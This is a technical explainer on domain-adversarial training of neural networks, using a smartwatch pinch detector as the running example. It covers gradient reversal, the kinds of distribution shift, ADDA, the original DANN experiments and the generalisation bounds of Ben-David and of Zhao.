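# Domain-adversarial training: learning features that ignore a nuisance variable

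## What problem does domain-adversarial training address?

Domain-adversarial training aims to keep a neural network's predictions accurate when the conditions of data collection change. Labelled training examples are expensive, so engineers often use whatever they can get in bulk: computer-generated images in place of photographs, or film reviews when the task is to judge book reviews. The network then makes more mistakes when it is applied to data unlike its training examples. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) proposed the method for such cases in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. Physicists have since adopted it because they train networks on simulated events and apply them to real detector recordings. *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (Kharuk, 2026) examines this practice in detail.

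### A pinch at the wrist

A watch might need to detect when its wearer pinches thumb and index finger together. The input X is a short window of readings from an accelerometer and a gyroscope, which measure acceleration and rotation. The label Y, which a neural network should predict, is "pinch" or "no pinch". The network's encoder turns X into a list of numbers Z, called features, and its label predictor turns Z into a probability that the window contains a pinch. The double-tap gesture that Apple (2023) added to its watches is a real example of such a product. It combines accelerometer, gyroscope and optical heart-sensor data to find the tiny wrist movements and changes in blood flow that occur when the wearer taps the two fingers together twice.

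Suppose nearly all the training examples come from people sitting down. This is realistic. Kaifosh and Reardon (2025), in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, describe a wristband that reads the electrical activity of muscles, and their participants sat in front of a computer while performing pinches and other gestures. An accelerometer on a resting arm gives an almost flat trace, and a pinch adds a small jolt, so treating every jolt as a pinch works very well. Engineers have written detectors by hand that use this rule. The one in *HOOV* (2023) sums the changes in the size of the wrist's acceleration between readings, gives older changes less weight, and registers a pinch when the total passes a threshold. *Cross, Dwell, or Pinch* (2025) reports 95.25% accuracy for a threshold on watch motion data after a filter removes the slower movements.

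A network trained on seated users can easily learn the same rule, since none of its examples contradict it. But footsteps also jolt the wrist, so when the user walks, the cue that separated pinches from everything else appears with every stride. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe this as a general weakness of training that only minimises average error on the training examples, because the network often learns features that go with the label in those examples but have no stable connection to it elsewhere.

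Walking makes gestures harder to recognize in more than one way. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *MobiGesture*, asked five people to make 17 arm gestures while standing, and while walking and jogging on a treadmill. When a person stood still, the size of the signal was enough to reveal a gesture. During jogging, the swing of the arm mixed with the gesture and hid where it began and ended. The gesture also changed shape, because people had to keep their pace while making it. These were large movements of the whole arm, and a pinch is much smaller, so arm swing probably hides it more easily. Apple's advice is consistent with this, though Apple gives no reason for it. Apple suggests that users whose watch misses the gesture try it "while sitting or standing still", and warns that some activities can set it off by accident.

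An experiment with a different wearable gives some idea of how much of the loss better training could recover. *Silent Speech Eyewear Interface* tested glasses that recognise 21 silently spoken commands. After training on data from stationary users, the system was right 76% of the time on stationary users and 48% of the time on walking ones. Training on walking data raised accuracy on walking users to 61%, so a little under half of the 28-point loss came from the mismatch between training and use. The rest probably came from walking making the signal harder to read. When users took the glasses off and put them back on, accuracy fell to 63%, but training on data from that same condition brought it back to 73%, close to the original level. A method that deals with mismatch may recover the loss that mismatch causes, but it cannot restore information that never reached the sensor.

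### Nuisance variables and domains

A nuisance variable, written D, is a factor that changes the input but should not change the prediction. For the pinch detector, nuisance variables include the user's motion, the user's identity, the model of watch and the tightness of the strap. Kaifosh and Reardon apply the term to participant identity, band placement and the power of the muscle signal. Arm posture can also be a nuisance variable. In *The effects of limb position and grasped load on hand gesture classification*, classifiers trained with the arm in one position and under one load reached median accuracies of only 68–75% when either changed. Whether a variable is a nuisance depends on the task, since a step counter must detect the walking that a pinch detector should ignore.

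A domain is a condition under which data are collected, with its own joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs and labels. "Sitting" and "walking" are two domains, and each user can also be a domain. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, sensibly restrict the term to differences in the process that generates the data. A new user, device or sensor position therefore creates a new domain, but converting the readings to other units does not. The source domain supplies labelled training data, and the target domain is where the model will be used. In the simplest version of the example, D has two values, sitting for the source and walking for the target.

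Napoli and Borin cite earlier studies in which activity recognition dropped by up to about 40% on unseen users or datasets. Their own comparison of phone positions shows that a nuisance variable can affect some labels more than others. When the same people carried the phone on a different part of the body, the signals for walking and climbing stairs changed substantially, while those for static activities changed much less.

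### What the engineer knows about the new conditions

In domain adaptation, the engineer has labelled data from the source domain and unlabelled data from the target domain. For the pinch detector, this means seated recordings in which someone has marked every pinch, plus hours of unmarked walking recordings. The unmarked recordings are easy to collect, since people only have to wear the watch, and they let the engineer compare the two domains directly. Ganin and colleagues designed their method for this setting.

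Domain generalisation is harder because the engineer has labelled data from several domains, perhaps twenty users, but must build a detector for a twenty-first who has supplied no data. Napoli and Borin point out that this is feasible only if the new domain shares some structure with the old ones. Features that look alike across the twenty known users may still differ for the new user if that person pinches in a way none of the others did.

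In the remaining setting, the nuisance is a quantity that the engineer measures for each example, and it may be continuous, as walking speed is. Zhao and colleagues' participants walked at 2 to 3 miles an hour and jogged at 4 to 6, and labeling them all "moving" would discard those differences. The signal power that Kaifosh and Reardon examined is also continuous. There may be no sharp line between source and target domains in this setting, only a range of speeds, some of which the training data cover better than others.

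### Three ways in which data can shift

Two domains can differ in several ways, which call for different remedies. An example with invented numbers helps distinguish them. In this example, we know only whether each window of the pinch detector's data contains a sharp spike. Among seated users, half the windows contain a pinch, and spikes appear in 90% of the pinch windows and 10% of the others. By Bayes' rule, a window with a spike then contains a pinch 90% of the time.

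**Covariate shift** means that P(X), the distribution of inputs, changes while P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Suppose that during walks the watch saves power by discarding three quarters of the windows without a spike, and that walking has no other effect. Spikes are then more common among the remaining windows, but a window with a spike is as likely to be a pinch as before.

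**Label shift** means that P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose people pinch less often when walking than when sitting, in only one window out of ten, but a pinch produces the same signal in both cases. A spike in the signal is then weaker evidence of a pinch when someone is walking, because pinches are rarer. Some papers call this "target shift", where "target" means the label, not the target domain.

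**Conditional shift** means that P(X | Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same. The example began with this problem. People pinch as often as before, but footsteps now put spikes in 60% of the windows without a pinch.

| Situation | Windows with a pinch | Pinch windows with a spike | Other windows with a spike | All windows with a spike | Spikes that are pinches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
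| Walking, covariate shift | 74% | 97% | 31% | 80% | 90% |
| Walking, label shift | 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| Walking, conditional shift | 50% | 90% | 60% | 75% | 60% |

This definition of conditional shift goes back to *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), and recent work such as *TAFFY* (2026) still uses it. Other writers use the term for any change in P(Y | X), which reverses the conditioning. Both definitions fit the last row of the table, because the meaning of a spike has also changed. Real walking probably changes both the pinch rate and the signal, a combination the 2013 paper calls generalized target shift.

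The categories can also overlap in a harmless way. Kharuk illustrates this with a standard test in which handwritten digits appear on coloured backgrounds. The images of each digit change, so P(X | Y) changes, but the colour carries no information about which digit it is and can be ignored without loss. The same would be true for the pinch detector if arm swing added only a slow wave to the trace and left the sharp jolt of a pinch intact. A network could then learn to ignore the wave.

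Without labels from the target domain, it is difficult to know which situation one is in, because unlabelled walking data reveal only P(X). In the table's last row, 75% of walking windows contain a spike because footsteps cause them. But the same 75% would appear if footsteps had no effect and people pinched in 81% of windows. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2020) calls conditional shift ill-posed for this reason. Unless one restricts how P(X | Y) may change, source data and unlabelled target data do not in general determine it. It can help to assume, for example, that the readings for each label only move and stretch, but someone has to justify that assumption from knowledge of the sensor and its users, because the unlabelled data alone cannot justify it.

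### The idea, and the difficulty in it

The label predictor learns to predict Y from the features, while a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the nuisance D from the same features. The encoder learns to produce features that help the label predictor but make D hard for the adversary to predict.

Ganin and colleagues create this opposition with a gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of the adversary's training signal on its way back to the encoder. In the watch example, the adversary would soon learn to detect walking from regular jolts, and training would push the encoder towards some other sign of a pinch, if the readings contain one. "Adversarial" refers to this opposition between two parts of one training procedure, not to defence against data that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier. The adversary is used only during training, so the finished detector consists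 of the encoder and the label predictor.

Domain-adversarial training assumes that features can lose the nuisance variable and still predict the label. This is possible with coloured digits but less clear with the pinch detector because, as Kharuk observes, the adversary cannot distinguish a nuisance difference between domains from a difference in the distribution of the label. If people pinch less often when they walk, even a feature that perfectly indicates a pinch helps the adversary predict who is walking, so training pushes the encoder to blur that feature. This raises the question of when training can remove a variable from the features without also removing what predicts the label.

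## How does a reversed gradient remove a variable from a network's features?

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. It then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Finally, it moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Domain-adversarial training changes this routine only by flipping the sign of the adversary's gradient as it passes back to the encoder.

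### Three networks and one objective

Ganin and colleagues named this arrangement the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. For the pinch detector, each batch would contain labeled seated windows and an equal number of unlabeled walking windows. The encoder, with weights θ, processes every window. The label predictor, with weights φ, receives only the features of the seated windows, and its errors make up the label loss. The adversary, with weights ψ, receives the features of all the windows and gives the probability that each comes from a seated user. The domain loss is the adversary's average error on the seated windows plus its average error on the walking ones. Walking windows have no labels, so they influence the encoder only through the domain loss.

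A single objective combines the two losses:

```
E(θ, φ, ψ) = L_label(θ, φ) − λ · L_domain(θ, ψ)
```

Training adjusts θ and φ to minimise E and ψ to maximise it. The domain loss enters E with a minus sign, so maximising E over ψ minimises the domain loss, as in ordinary classifier training. Minimising E over θ means finding features with a low label loss and a high domain loss. The adversarial weight λ sets how much extra label loss is acceptable for a given rise in domain loss. The solution is a saddle point, where changing only θ and φ cannot lower E and changing only ψ cannot raise it.

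Ganin and colleagues search for it with three updates, in which μ is the learning rate, or step size:

```
encoder:          θ ← θ − μ (∂L_label/∂θ − λ · ∂L_domain/∂θ)
label predictor:  φ ← φ − μ · ∂L_label/∂φ
adversary:        ψ ← ψ − μ · λ · ∂L_domain/∂ψ
```

The only unusual part is the minus sign inside the brackets on the first line. With a plus sign there, these would be the updates for an ordinary network with two outputs, and the encoder would learn features that reveal the domain.

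### The gradient reversal layer

Deep-learning software normally updates all the weights to lower a single loss. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) fit the three updates into this routine by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer has no weights. It returns its input unchanged on the forward pass, so R(z) = z, and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. No mathematical function has both properties, because the derivative of R(z) = z is 1, but software lets a programmer define the two passes separately.

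```
reverse(z, λ):
    forward:   return z
    backward:  receive gradient g, return −λ · g

for each training step:
    x_s, y_s ← labelled batch from the source domain
    x_t      ← unlabelled batch from the target domain
    z_s, z_t ← encoder(x_s), encoder(x_t)
    L_label  ← loss(label_predictor(z_s), y_s)
    L_domain ← loss(adversary(reverse(z_s, λ)), 1)
             + loss(adversary(reverse(z_t, λ)), 0)
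    take one descent step on L_label + L_domain, for all weights
```

The last line adds the domain loss. Equation 18 in the longer paper by Ganin and colleagues instead subtracts λ times the domain loss, even though the reversal layer is already inside that loss. For the encoder, the two minus signs cancel, so descent on the printed formula would produce features that help the adversary. The adversary sits beyond the reversal layer and receives only the outer minus sign, so its predictions would get worse. Both effects are the opposite of the updates that the same paper lists. Code should therefore add the loss, as in Ganin and Lempitsky's earlier paper.

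The two papers also differ on whether λ scales the adversary's own step. It does in the updates above, but in the pseudocode λ scales only the gradient that goes back to the encoder. Ganin and colleagues left the adversary's step unscaled in their image experiments so that the adversary would train as fast as the label predictor. They raised λ gradually from 0, and an adversary whose step is scaled by λ learns nothing while λ is 0.

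### One update by hand

A network with three weights can show what the reversal does. The encoder multiplies its input, 1, by 0.5, so the feature is 0.5. The label predictor and the adversary each multiply the feature by 1 and convert the result s to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s). The window contains a pinch and comes from a seated user, so the correct answer for both is 1.

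The label predictor and the adversary both output 0.622. The logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so each loss is 0.474. The gradient of each loss with respect to the encoder's weight is the output minus the correct answer, times that network's weight, times the input: (0.622 − 1) × 1 × 1 = −0.378. The negative sign means that a larger encoder weight would reduce both losses. The reversal layer then multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ. The last column of the table uses a learning rate of 0.1.

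| λ | Gradient from the label loss | Gradient from the domain loss, reversed | Total | Encoder weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.378 | 0 | −0.378 | 0.538 |
| 0.5 | −0.378 | +0.189 | −0.189 | 0.519 |
| 1 | −0.378 | +0.378 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | −0.378 | +0.755 | +0.378 | 0.462 |

At λ = 0.5 the encoder learns the feature at half the normal speed. At λ = 1 it stops learning the feature, even though the feature is just as useful for detecting pinches as before, and at λ = 2 it starts to unlearn it. These values can also be used to test an implementation. At λ = 1 the encoder's gradient should be 0, but code that follows the misprinted formula will return −0.755.

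If the feature did not help to predict the domain, the adversary's weight on it would be 0. The adversary would then send back no gradient, and the encoder would learn the feature at full speed whatever the value of λ. The reversal therefore acts only on features that the adversary currently uses, regardless of why they predict the domain.

Suppose the batch contains both the seated window and a walking window with an input of −1, for which the adversary's correct answer is 0. The walking window has no label, so it adds nothing to the label loss, but its reversed domain gradient adds another +0.378λ. The total is now −0.378 + 0.755λ, so the encoder stops learning the feature at λ = 0.5 instead of 1.

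### What an ideal adversary measures

The domain loss has a precise meaning when the adversary is as good as it can be. Take a point in feature space where seated windows have density p and walking windows have density q. An adversary that outputs the probability a for "sitting" contributes −p log a − q log(1 − a) to the domain loss at that point, and this is smallest when a = p/(p + q). Putting that value back into the loss and adding up over all points gives

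```
lowest possible L_domain = 2 log 2 − 2 · JSD
```

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two feature distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and log 2 when they do not overlap at all.

The proof comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced a method for producing artificial images. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. In domain-adversarial training, the encoder takes the place of the generator, and features from two domains take the place of real and artificial images. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the ideal discriminator as the Bayes classifier for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

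If a fair coin decides whether to draw a seated or a walking window, the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals the information that the window's features carry about the result of the toss, between 0 and 1 bit. With an ideal adversary, the encoder therefore minimises the label loss plus 2λ times this information (in nats), so λ sets how heavily information about the domain is penalised.

In the invented figures, spikes appeared in 50% of seated windows and, when footsteps caused some of them, in 75% of walking windows. If the only feature is whether a window has a spike, an ideal adversary identifies the domain correctly 62.5% of the time, and the feature carries about 0.05 bits of information about the domain. In the label-shift case, where people simply pinched less often while walking, spikes appeared in only 18% of walking windows, and the feature carries about 0.085 bits. The penalty is larger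 in that case, even though footsteps no longer interfere with the feature.

A real adversary has limited size and trains for a limited number of steps, so its loss is higher than the ideal one and implies too small a divergence. The encoder can therefore raise the domain loss either by discarding information about the domain or by keeping it in a form that this adversary has not learned to use. A bound on the error in a new domain motivated the method, but Shui, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond H-Divergence* that this bound uses a different measure, the H-divergence, which is not equivalent to the divergence implied by the adversary's loss.

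### Simultaneous and alternating updates

Gradient reversal updates all three networks in one backward pass. The two-window example shows that these updates need not converge to a saddle point, although Ganin and colleagues state that they do. Without the label loss and with λ set to 1, the domain loss depends only on the product of the encoder's weight w and the adversary's weight u. The saddle point is at w = u = 0, where the feature carries no information and the adversary outputs one half for every window. Near that point, each step changes w by −μu and u by +μw, so the weights circle the saddle point and drift slightly away from it. With a learning rate μ of 0.1, one full turn takes about 63 steps and ends about 37% further out. With a learning rate of 0.01, the drift per turn is only 3%.

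A full network has a label loss and many more weights, so its behaviour is harder to predict, but the difficulty remains. *Domain Adversarial Training* (2022) analyses the method as a game and finds that standard optimisers can violate the conditions that guarantee convergence, so training needs careful tuning and small learning rates. It proposes replacing these optimisers with more accurate numerical solvers, which did better than strong baselines in its experiments.

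Another option is to alternate the two networks' updates. Goodfellow and colleagues update the discriminator k times, then the generator once, to keep the discriminator close to its optimum. They used k = 1 in their experiments. Training the discriminator to completion each time would take too much computation and would overfit a finite data set. In the two-weight example, updating the adversary and then the encoder stops the outward drift near the saddle point, although the weights still circle it.

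### Vanishing gradients

A near-optimal adversary measures the divergence more accurately, but it can leave the encoder with almost no gradient to learn from. Suppose it correctly assigns a walking window a probability of only 0.0067 of being a seated one. Under gradient reversal, the gradient at the adversary's output, before the logistic function, is also 0.0067. The domain loss for this window is close to zero, and a small change in the features would hardly raise it. If the two feature distributions do not overlap, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at log 2 however far apart they are, so it provides no gradient to train the encoder. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Residual Transform Networks* (2018) identifies this as a problem for adversarial domain adaptation.

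Goodfellow and colleagues had the same problem early in training, when artificial images are easy to recognise, so they gave the generator a different loss. In the watch example, the encoder would minimise minus the logarithm of the probability that the adversary gives to the wrong domain ("sitting" for a walking window). The gradient at the adversary's output then points the same way, but its size is 0.993 instead of 0.0067, about 148 times as large. Researchers call this the non-saturating loss, and code can implement it by swapping the domain labels when updating the encoder.

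The larger gradient is not always better. *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017) cautions that a gradient can be nonzero without being useful. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves that the non-saturating loss causes very unstable updates when the discriminator is a noisy approximation of the ideal one, as it generally is in practice. Ganin and Lempitsky tried swapped labels and saw no significant improvement.

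### A separate encoder for the new domain

Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, combined alternating updates and the non-saturating loss in a method they call ADDA. It works in stages:

1. Train an encoder and a label predictor on labelled source data in the ordinary way, then freeze both.
2. Copy the encoder to make a second one for the target domain.
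3. Train an adversary to distinguish source features from target features, and train the second encoder with swapped labels until its features resemble the frozen ones.
4. In use, pass target data through the second encoder and then through the original label predictor.

Freezing the source encoder prevents one kind of oscillation. Tzeng and colleagues explain that if both feature distributions can move, the adversary can flip its predictions once the encoder reaches its optimum, and the encoder then has to start moving the other way. Some of the same researchers had earlier addressed this problem with domain confusion, which trains the encoder until the adversary gives each domain a probability of one half.

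The table gives accuracy on digit images. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. Tzeng and colleagues took the SVHN to MNIST result for gradient reversal from Ganin and colleagues.

| Method | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST | SVHN to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 75.2% | 57.1% | 60.1% |
| Gradient reversal | 77.1% | 73.0% | 73.9% |
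| Domain confusion | 79.1% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| ADDA | 89.4% | 90.1% | 76.0% |

ADDA did much better than gradient reversal on the two transfers between handwritten collections and slightly better on the third. ADDA changes the loss, the weight sharing and the order of training together, so the reason for the gain is hard to identify. Ganin and Lempitsky's negative result with swapped labels suggests that the loss alone explains little of it.

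With ADDA, the pinch detector would also need separate encoders for seated and walking users. The seated encoder would still rely on jolts, because ADDA doesn't change it, and the walking encoder would learn to produce features with a similar distribution. To choose between them, the watch would have to detect whether its user was walking. Gradient reversal trains a single encoder for both conditions.

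### The original experiments

Ganin and colleagues first tested DANN on a problem small enough to plot. The source data were 300 points in two interlocking crescents, one for each label. The target data were 300 unlabelled points from the same crescents, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units separated the source crescents but misclassified some of the rotated points, while DANN classified both sets perfectly. The researchers also attached an adversary to the ordinary network, but kept its gradient from reaching the hidden layer. This adversary learned the approximate angle of rotation, while DANN's adversary did not. The ordinary network also had two prominent groups of hidden units that helped to reveal the rotation, and these were absent from DANN.

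DANN helped much less on real text. The task was to decide whether an Amazon review was favourable, with training on one kind of product and testing on another. Four kinds of product (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances) make twelve such transfers, each with 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. DANN was more accurate than the same network without an adversary on nine transfers, equal on one and less accurate on two. Ganin and colleagues report a probability of 0.87 that DANN is significantly better, but the average gain was only 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from one transfer, DVDs to electronics, where accuracy rose from 73.2% to 75.4%. The largest loss was 1.4 points, from books to electronics.

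The benefit was larger, about one point on average, when both networks started from features that another method had learned by reconstructing corrupted reviews. Those features complicate the case for hiding the domain, because they were known to help with transfer between products even though a simple classifier could tell the products apart more easily from them than from the raw word counts. Adding DANN made the products harder to distinguish and still raised accuracy on nine of the twelve transfers.

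The method became known for its image experiments. In the table, MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended into patches of colour photographs, and the synthetic numbers are about 500,000 images made from computer fonts. The traffic signs fall into 43 classes. Training with target labels gives higher accuracy than ordinary training, and the last column shows the share of that gap that DANN closed.

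| Source to target | Ordinary training | DANN | Training with target labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.25% | 76.66% | 95.96% | 56% |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.74% | 91.09% | 92.20% | 80% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.90% | 73.85% | 99.42% | 43% |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 79.00% | 88.65% | 99.80% | 46% |

The paper reports 52.9% for the first gap, but its accuracies give 56%. The exact size of these gains deserves little weight. Ganin and Lempitsky's earlier paper reports the same four transfers, but its accuracy from SVHN to MNIST rose from 59.19% to 71.07%, a gain of 12 points compared with 19 points in the later paper. DANN improved on ordinary training in all four transfers in both papers, which is better evidence than any single figure.

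Results were similar for photographs of office objects. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 73.0% when the source was Amazon product pictures and the target was webcam images. For transfers between the webcam and a better camera, accuracy was already at least 96% and rose by at most 1.4 points.

DANN failed on the transfer from MNIST's handwritten digits to SVHN's house numbers. A network trained on MNIST recognised about 25% of the house numbers, and adding the adversary did not improve on that. Ganin and colleagues think a difference in the features learned without adaptation probably explains why the method worked from SVHN to MNIST but not the other way. A network trained on SVHN's varied street photographs already placed the two kinds of digit close together, while one trained on MNIST kept them far apart.

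## Why should features that hide the domain work in a new domain?

Ganin and colleagues based the idea of hiding the domain on a theorem. The theorem puts an upper limit on a predictor's error (the proportion of examples it gets wrong) in the target domain, and one part of that limit shrinks as the two domains become harder to tell apart. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard version.

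### Measuring how far apart two domains are

The theorem needs a number for the difference between two domains. One candidate is the L1 divergence, which is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two domains give to any set of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues reject it because it can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it counts differences that would never affect the predictors in use. The H-divergence considers only sets that some predictor can pick out:

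```
d_H(S, T) = 2 · max over h in H of | P_S(h = 1) − P_T(h = 1) |
```

S and T are the source and target domains, and H is the set of predictors that training can choose from, such as those given by all the settings of a network's weights. The divergence lies between 0 and 2 and depends heavily on H. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two extremes. The divergence is 0 for any pair of domains if H contains only the predictors "always yes" and "always no", and it equals the L1 divergence if H contains every possible predictor.

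In the invented pinch data, footsteps raised the share of windows with a spike from 50% to 75%. If the spike is the only feature, the H-divergence is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

The predictor that achieves the maximum is also the best one in H for telling the domains apart, so an engineer can estimate the divergence by training a domain classifier. If it gets a fraction e of examples wrong, on equal numbers from each domain, the estimate is

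```
proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2e)
```

The distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing (e = 0.5), 1 when e = 0.25 and 1.8 when e = 0.05. For the spike feature, the best classifier has e = 0.375, so the distance is again 0.5. To compute the distance, Ganin and colleagues train linear classifiers on half of the data and take the lowest error on the other half.

The estimate tends to be too low because finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general, and the engineer's classifier may not be the best one. A small proxy distance therefore shows that this classifier failed to separate the domains, but another predictor in H might still succeed.

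### The bound and its proof

For every predictor in H, Ben-David and colleagues prove that

```
target error ≤ source error + ½ · d_HΔH(S, T) + J
```

J is the joint error, the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single predictor in H can reach. The papers call it λ, but this report uses λ for the adversarial weight. The divergence has a new subscript because it now covers the sets of inputs where two predictors in H disagree.

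The proof compares the trained predictor h with the predictor h* that achieves J. If h gets a window wrong, then either h* gets it wrong too or the two disagree about it. The error of h is therefore at most the error of h* plus their rate of disagreement. This is the triangle inequality, and the proof uses it twice:

```
target error of h
  ≤ target error of h* + target disagreement of h and h*
  ≤ target error of h* + source disagreement of h and h* + ½ · d_HΔH
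  ≤ target error of h* + source error of h* + source error of h + ½ · d_HΔH
  = source error of h + ½ · d_HΔH + J
```

The second step moves from the target domain to the source domain. It holds because, by the definition of the divergence, the rate at which two predictors disagree differs between the domains by at most half of d_HΔH. Unlabelled walking data are enough to estimate this term because disagreement does not depend on the correct labels.

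The source error measures how well the detector works on seated users. The divergence limits how much more the detector can disagree with h* on walking users than on seated ones. J measures how well any single rule can work for both groups. If J is large, we cannot rely on seated data to produce a good detector for walking users.

A small divergence alone doesn't make features useful. Zhao and colleagues point out that an encoder that gives every input the same features makes the divergence zero but removes all the information that could predict the label. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues came close to this extreme with an experiment in their earlier theory paper, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. The task was to label words in biomedical abstracts as nouns, verbs and so on, after training on 100 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They compared the raw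 features, 200 random combinations of them, and features from structural correspondence learning, which describes each feature by how often it occurs with others that are common in both domains.

| Features | Training loss | Proxy A-distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

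A classifier using the raw features could distinguish newspaper text from biomedical text about 95% of the time. Random combinations of those features hid the domain nearly as well as structural correspondence learning did, but more than doubled the target error because they also hid the grammar.

The bound shows which quantities matter but rarely gives a useful number. With finite samples, it needs a correction that grows with the complexity of H. In their 2010 experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues used linear classifiers on 1,600 word and phrase counts, with 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind of product. At 95% confidence, the correction is then about 9, although no error can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews of each kind. The theorem in the earlier paper also assumes a fixed encoder, while domain-adversarial training learns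 the encoder from the same samples.

### How capable the adversary has to be

In domain-adversarial training, the adversary takes the place of the domain classifier, and the bound applies to the features instead of the raw inputs. H is then the set of functions that the label predictor can compute from those features. Ganin and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only if the adversary can compute all of these functions too.

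A linear adversary can miss domain information that the label predictor can use. Suppose the encoder turns each window into two numbers. Seated windows become (1, 1) if they contain a pinch and (−1, −1) if they do not. Walking windows become (1, −1) or (−1, 1), equally often. Both domains have the same average, so a linear adversary minimizes the logistic loss by outputting one half for every window. It then sends no gradient to the encoder, and training appears to have succeeded. But a label predictor with a hidden layer can detect whether the two numbers have the same sign, which identifies the domain perfectly. It could therefore label all the seated windows correctly while getting every walking window wrong.

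The 2010 bound requires a more expressive adversary, because its divergence covers the regions where two label predictors disagree. Two linear predictors can disagree on a region that no linear adversary can pick out, but that a network with two hidden units can. A linear label predictor therefore needs an adversary with a hidden layer. Ganin and colleagues used the earlier version of the theorem, whose proof assumes that a single predictor can pick out such regions. In their experiments on reviews, both the label predictor and the adversary were linear, which meets their own condition but not that of the 2010 bound. In most of their image experiments, the adversary had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a choice they call arbitrary.

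### A bound without the joint error

J is hard to interpret because it depends on which predictors H happens to contain. Zhao and colleagues replace it with a direct comparison of how the two domains assign labels. Let f_S(x) be the probability that a seated window x contains a pinch, and f_T(x) the same for a walking window. Their Theorem 4.1 is

```
target error ≤ source error + d(S, T) + min( E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| )
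```

The last term is the average difference between the two labelling functions over seated or walking windows, whichever average is smaller. The divergence d covers the regions where two predictors' outputs differ by more than some threshold, and it omits the factor of 2. The proof has the same structure as before, with a labelling function in place of h*. Zhao and colleagues state the theorem for any class of predictors, but their proof needs both labelling functions to belong to the class.

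Under covariate shift, the source and target domains have the same labelling function, so the last term of the bound is zero. A small source error and a small divergence then guarantee a small target error.

In the invented pinch data, the detector reports a pinch whenever it finds a spike, which gives it a 10% error on seated users. The divergence term is the same in both bounds.

| Change when walking | Divergence term | J | Ben-David bound | Labelling difference | Zhao bound | Actual error |
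|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 30% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Label shift | 32% | 20% | 62% | 14% | 56% | 10% |
| Conditional shift | 25% | 45% | 80% | 20% | 55% | 35% |

Both bounds hold but are loose. The bound with J is looser here partly because J counts the detector's unavoidable 10% error once for each domain. The divergence is smallest in the only case where walking makes the detector worse, which is a greater concern for the method. In these data, the rise in error appears in J and in the labelling difference.

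Even under covariate shift, where the labelling functions of the inputs are identical in both domains, the encoder can make the labelling functions of the features differ, and those are the ones that matter. In the covariate-shift example, half the seated windows and 74% of the walking windows contain a pinch. If an encoder gave every window the same features, the probability of a pinch given those features would be 50% for seated users and 74% for walking ones, so the last term would rise from 0 to 24%.

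### What happened to the distance on Amazon reviews

To check whether DANN reduces the divergence in practice, Ganin and colleagues measured proxy distances between products in the Amazon reviews. The distances were smaller with DANN's features than with either the raw word counts or the features of an ordinary network with the same number of hidden units.

The features that marginalized stacked denoising autoencoders (mSDA) learned from corrupted reviews are an awkward case, because they had larger proxy distances than the raw counts but improved transfer far more than DANN did. Averaged over the twelve transfers, an ordinary network reached 76.1% accuracy on the raw counts and 80.3% on mSDA features. Training with the adversary on the raw counts gave only 76.3%.

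The mSDA result is strictly consistent with the theorem, although Ganin and colleagues write that mSDA "seems to contradict the theory". The theorem only sets an upper limit, and a larger divergence can go with a smaller source error or a smaller J. The mSDA features may have made it easier to find one rule that works for several products. But the result undermines using proxy distance to choose between kinds of features.

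The distance has predicted error better when the features stay the same and only the domains change. In their 2010 experiments, Ben-David and colleagues trained on reviews of one kind of product and tested on reviews of another, and the proxy distance correlated well with the resulting loss. When the target domain was clothing reviews, training on more distant kinds of product gave higher errors. An engineer could reasonably use the distance to decide which of several existing data sets most resembles the new conditions.

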